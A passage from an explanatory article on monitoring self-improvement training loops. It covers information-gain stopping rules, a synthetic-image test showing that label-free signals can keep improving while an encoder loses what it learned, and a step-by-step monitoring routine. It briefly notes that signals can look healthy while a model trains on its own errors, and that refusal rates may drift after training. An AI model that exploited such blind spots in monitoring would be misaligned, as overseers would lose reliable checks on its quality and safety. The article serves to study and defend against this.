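| Absolute Zero | 41.6% | 47.2% (7) | 48.1% (8) | 48.3% (9) |
| R-Zero | 44.3% | 47.9% (8) | 48.6% (10) | 48.7% (9) |
| R-Diverse | 45.5% | 48.4% (7) | 49.6% (9) | 49.9% (8) |
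| Average of six | 39.0% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Using information gain to choose a round recovered most of what the loops lost by running to round 15. Labelled problems still did slightly better, so information gain is a substitute only when a developer has none. Round 15 is also a weak baseline, because most of these loops peaked between rounds 7 and 9. Stopping them all at round 7 might have done about as well, but the researchers didn't test a fixed earlier round.

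The measure added 2.2% to the computing needed for a round with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it was fairly stable. With only a quarter of each round's text, it chose the same stopping round as with the full text in 77.6% of trials and was never more than two rounds off. It fell below the threshold one round before the peak with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. It failed when a loop switched from mathematics to programming halfway through and the small model had learned only from the mathematics. In that case it fell below the threshold two rounds after the peak, and retraining the small model on the first programming round fixed the delay.

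The larger limitation is that information gain measures whether the text is new, not whether it is correct. In the 60% and 95% example, the gain is about −0.14 nats, again whether the popular answer is right or wrong. A proposer that invents new kinds of badly labelled problems could keep the gain high while the model trains on its own mistakes. A low gain is therefore a good reason to consider stopping, but a high one doesn't justify continuing. Wang and colleagues also didn't test loops in which a learned judge supplies the reward.

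### A test with known answers in image encoders

Researchers rarely know exactly what a model should still be able to do at each point in training, so it is hard to test whether a signal detects lost abilities. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, avoided this problem by using artificial images. A program generated each image from three numbers, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. Kakati then trained small image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, without giving them those numbers.

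At each saved checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted a linear formula that predicted the three numbers from its features. The formula's accuracy on new images measured how much information about those numbers the encoder had kept. In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, this accuracy rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile the training loss kept falling, which normally indicates progress.

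Kakati also tracked 11 signals that need no labels, including the loss and several measures of how evenly the features spread over directions. At every checkpoint after the decline began, eight of the 11 looked better for the runs that declined than for those that didn't. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes helped little. Even the best combination of signal and method, chosen after seeing the results, raised an alarm within ten epochs in only nine of 26 declines, and it also raised false alarms.

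In every affected run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came after the decline had begun. Choosing either that checkpoint or the final one lowered the accuracy measure by a median of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect score.

One version of LiDAR, a measure that compares groups of related images, detected most declines. LiDAR normally uses groups that share both shape and energy, but Kakati had accidentally built groups that shared only energy. This version worked because it contained outside information about which numbers described shape and which described energy. A developer wouldn't have that information for ordinary images. Even with that information, the signal rose during the decline, so anyone using it as a quality score would have mistaken the loss for progress.

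These encoders weren't language models, and they didn't train on their own outputs. The experiment covers one image generator and a simplified training method, and it can't show how often label-free signals fail in self-improvement loops. But it does show that these signals can improve steadily while a model loses what it learned.

Developers of language models can borrow the design. A program can generate any number of sums or text-editing tasks with known answers, as in Strozzi's experiment, and the loop never has to train on them. These tasks only detect losses in the skills they use, so a model could stay good at arithmetic and still get worse at explaining a contract.

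### A monitoring routine

The developer should prepare the test before the first round, because nobody can choose it fairly after seeing the results. The test's known answers work like Zhou's hidden anchor, which measured the loop without guiding it.

1. Set aside about 200 labelled problems that the starting model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and a smaller group that it almost never solves. If there aren't enough labelled problems to choose from, add generated ones.
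2. Test the starting model on them several times, with at least 16 answers per problem, and count how many problems it seems to gain and lose. These counts are the floor for later comparisons. For the rarely solved problems, Xu and colleagues found that four repeats gave an unreliable estimate of chance gains, while nine gave a fairly stable one.
3. After each round, repeat the test with the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit. Compare the gains and losses with the floor, and compare average accuracy with the starting model and the best version so far.
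4. Record the share of answers that reach the length limit, the average length and the share with no readable final answer. Read a sample of outputs whenever one of these changes sharply.
5. Calculate the information gain. If it stays below the threshold for two rounds and the labelled problems show no improvement, stop.
6. Save every version. When the loop stops, return to the best one, not the last.

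The developer also has to decide in advance how many losses are acceptable. A ratio of 0.7 may be fine for a research model, but for a model that people already rely on, 11 new failures in 200 familiar tasks could matter more than 15 new successes. Reading the lost problems helps with this decision, because a cluster on one topic suggests a specific fault traceable to the training data. To compare two methods, the developer needs at least three training runs of each, since a single run gave the wrong impression of majority voting.

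Behaviour outside the trained task needs its own test, and small tests can easily give false alarms. With ten prompts, one of the STaR models seemed to refuse harmful requests 10 points less often after training. With 50 prompts, three repeats on the same saved models gave falls of 5, 1 and 0.5 points. The majority-vote model's refusal rate fell by 11.5 points in one repeat and by 1.5 and 0.5 in the other two. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any real change was probably smaller than about 11 points. They sampled four answers to each prompt, but answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so a more sensitive test would need more prompts.

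Checking essays and advice for decline requires blind comparisons between the new model's answers and the starting model's, on a fixed set of requests that the loop never trains on. Some requests should contain facts that a person or program can check in the answers, such as a deadline to include in a letter of complaint. A preference score alone could miss a decline if the new letters read better but get the deadline wrong more often.
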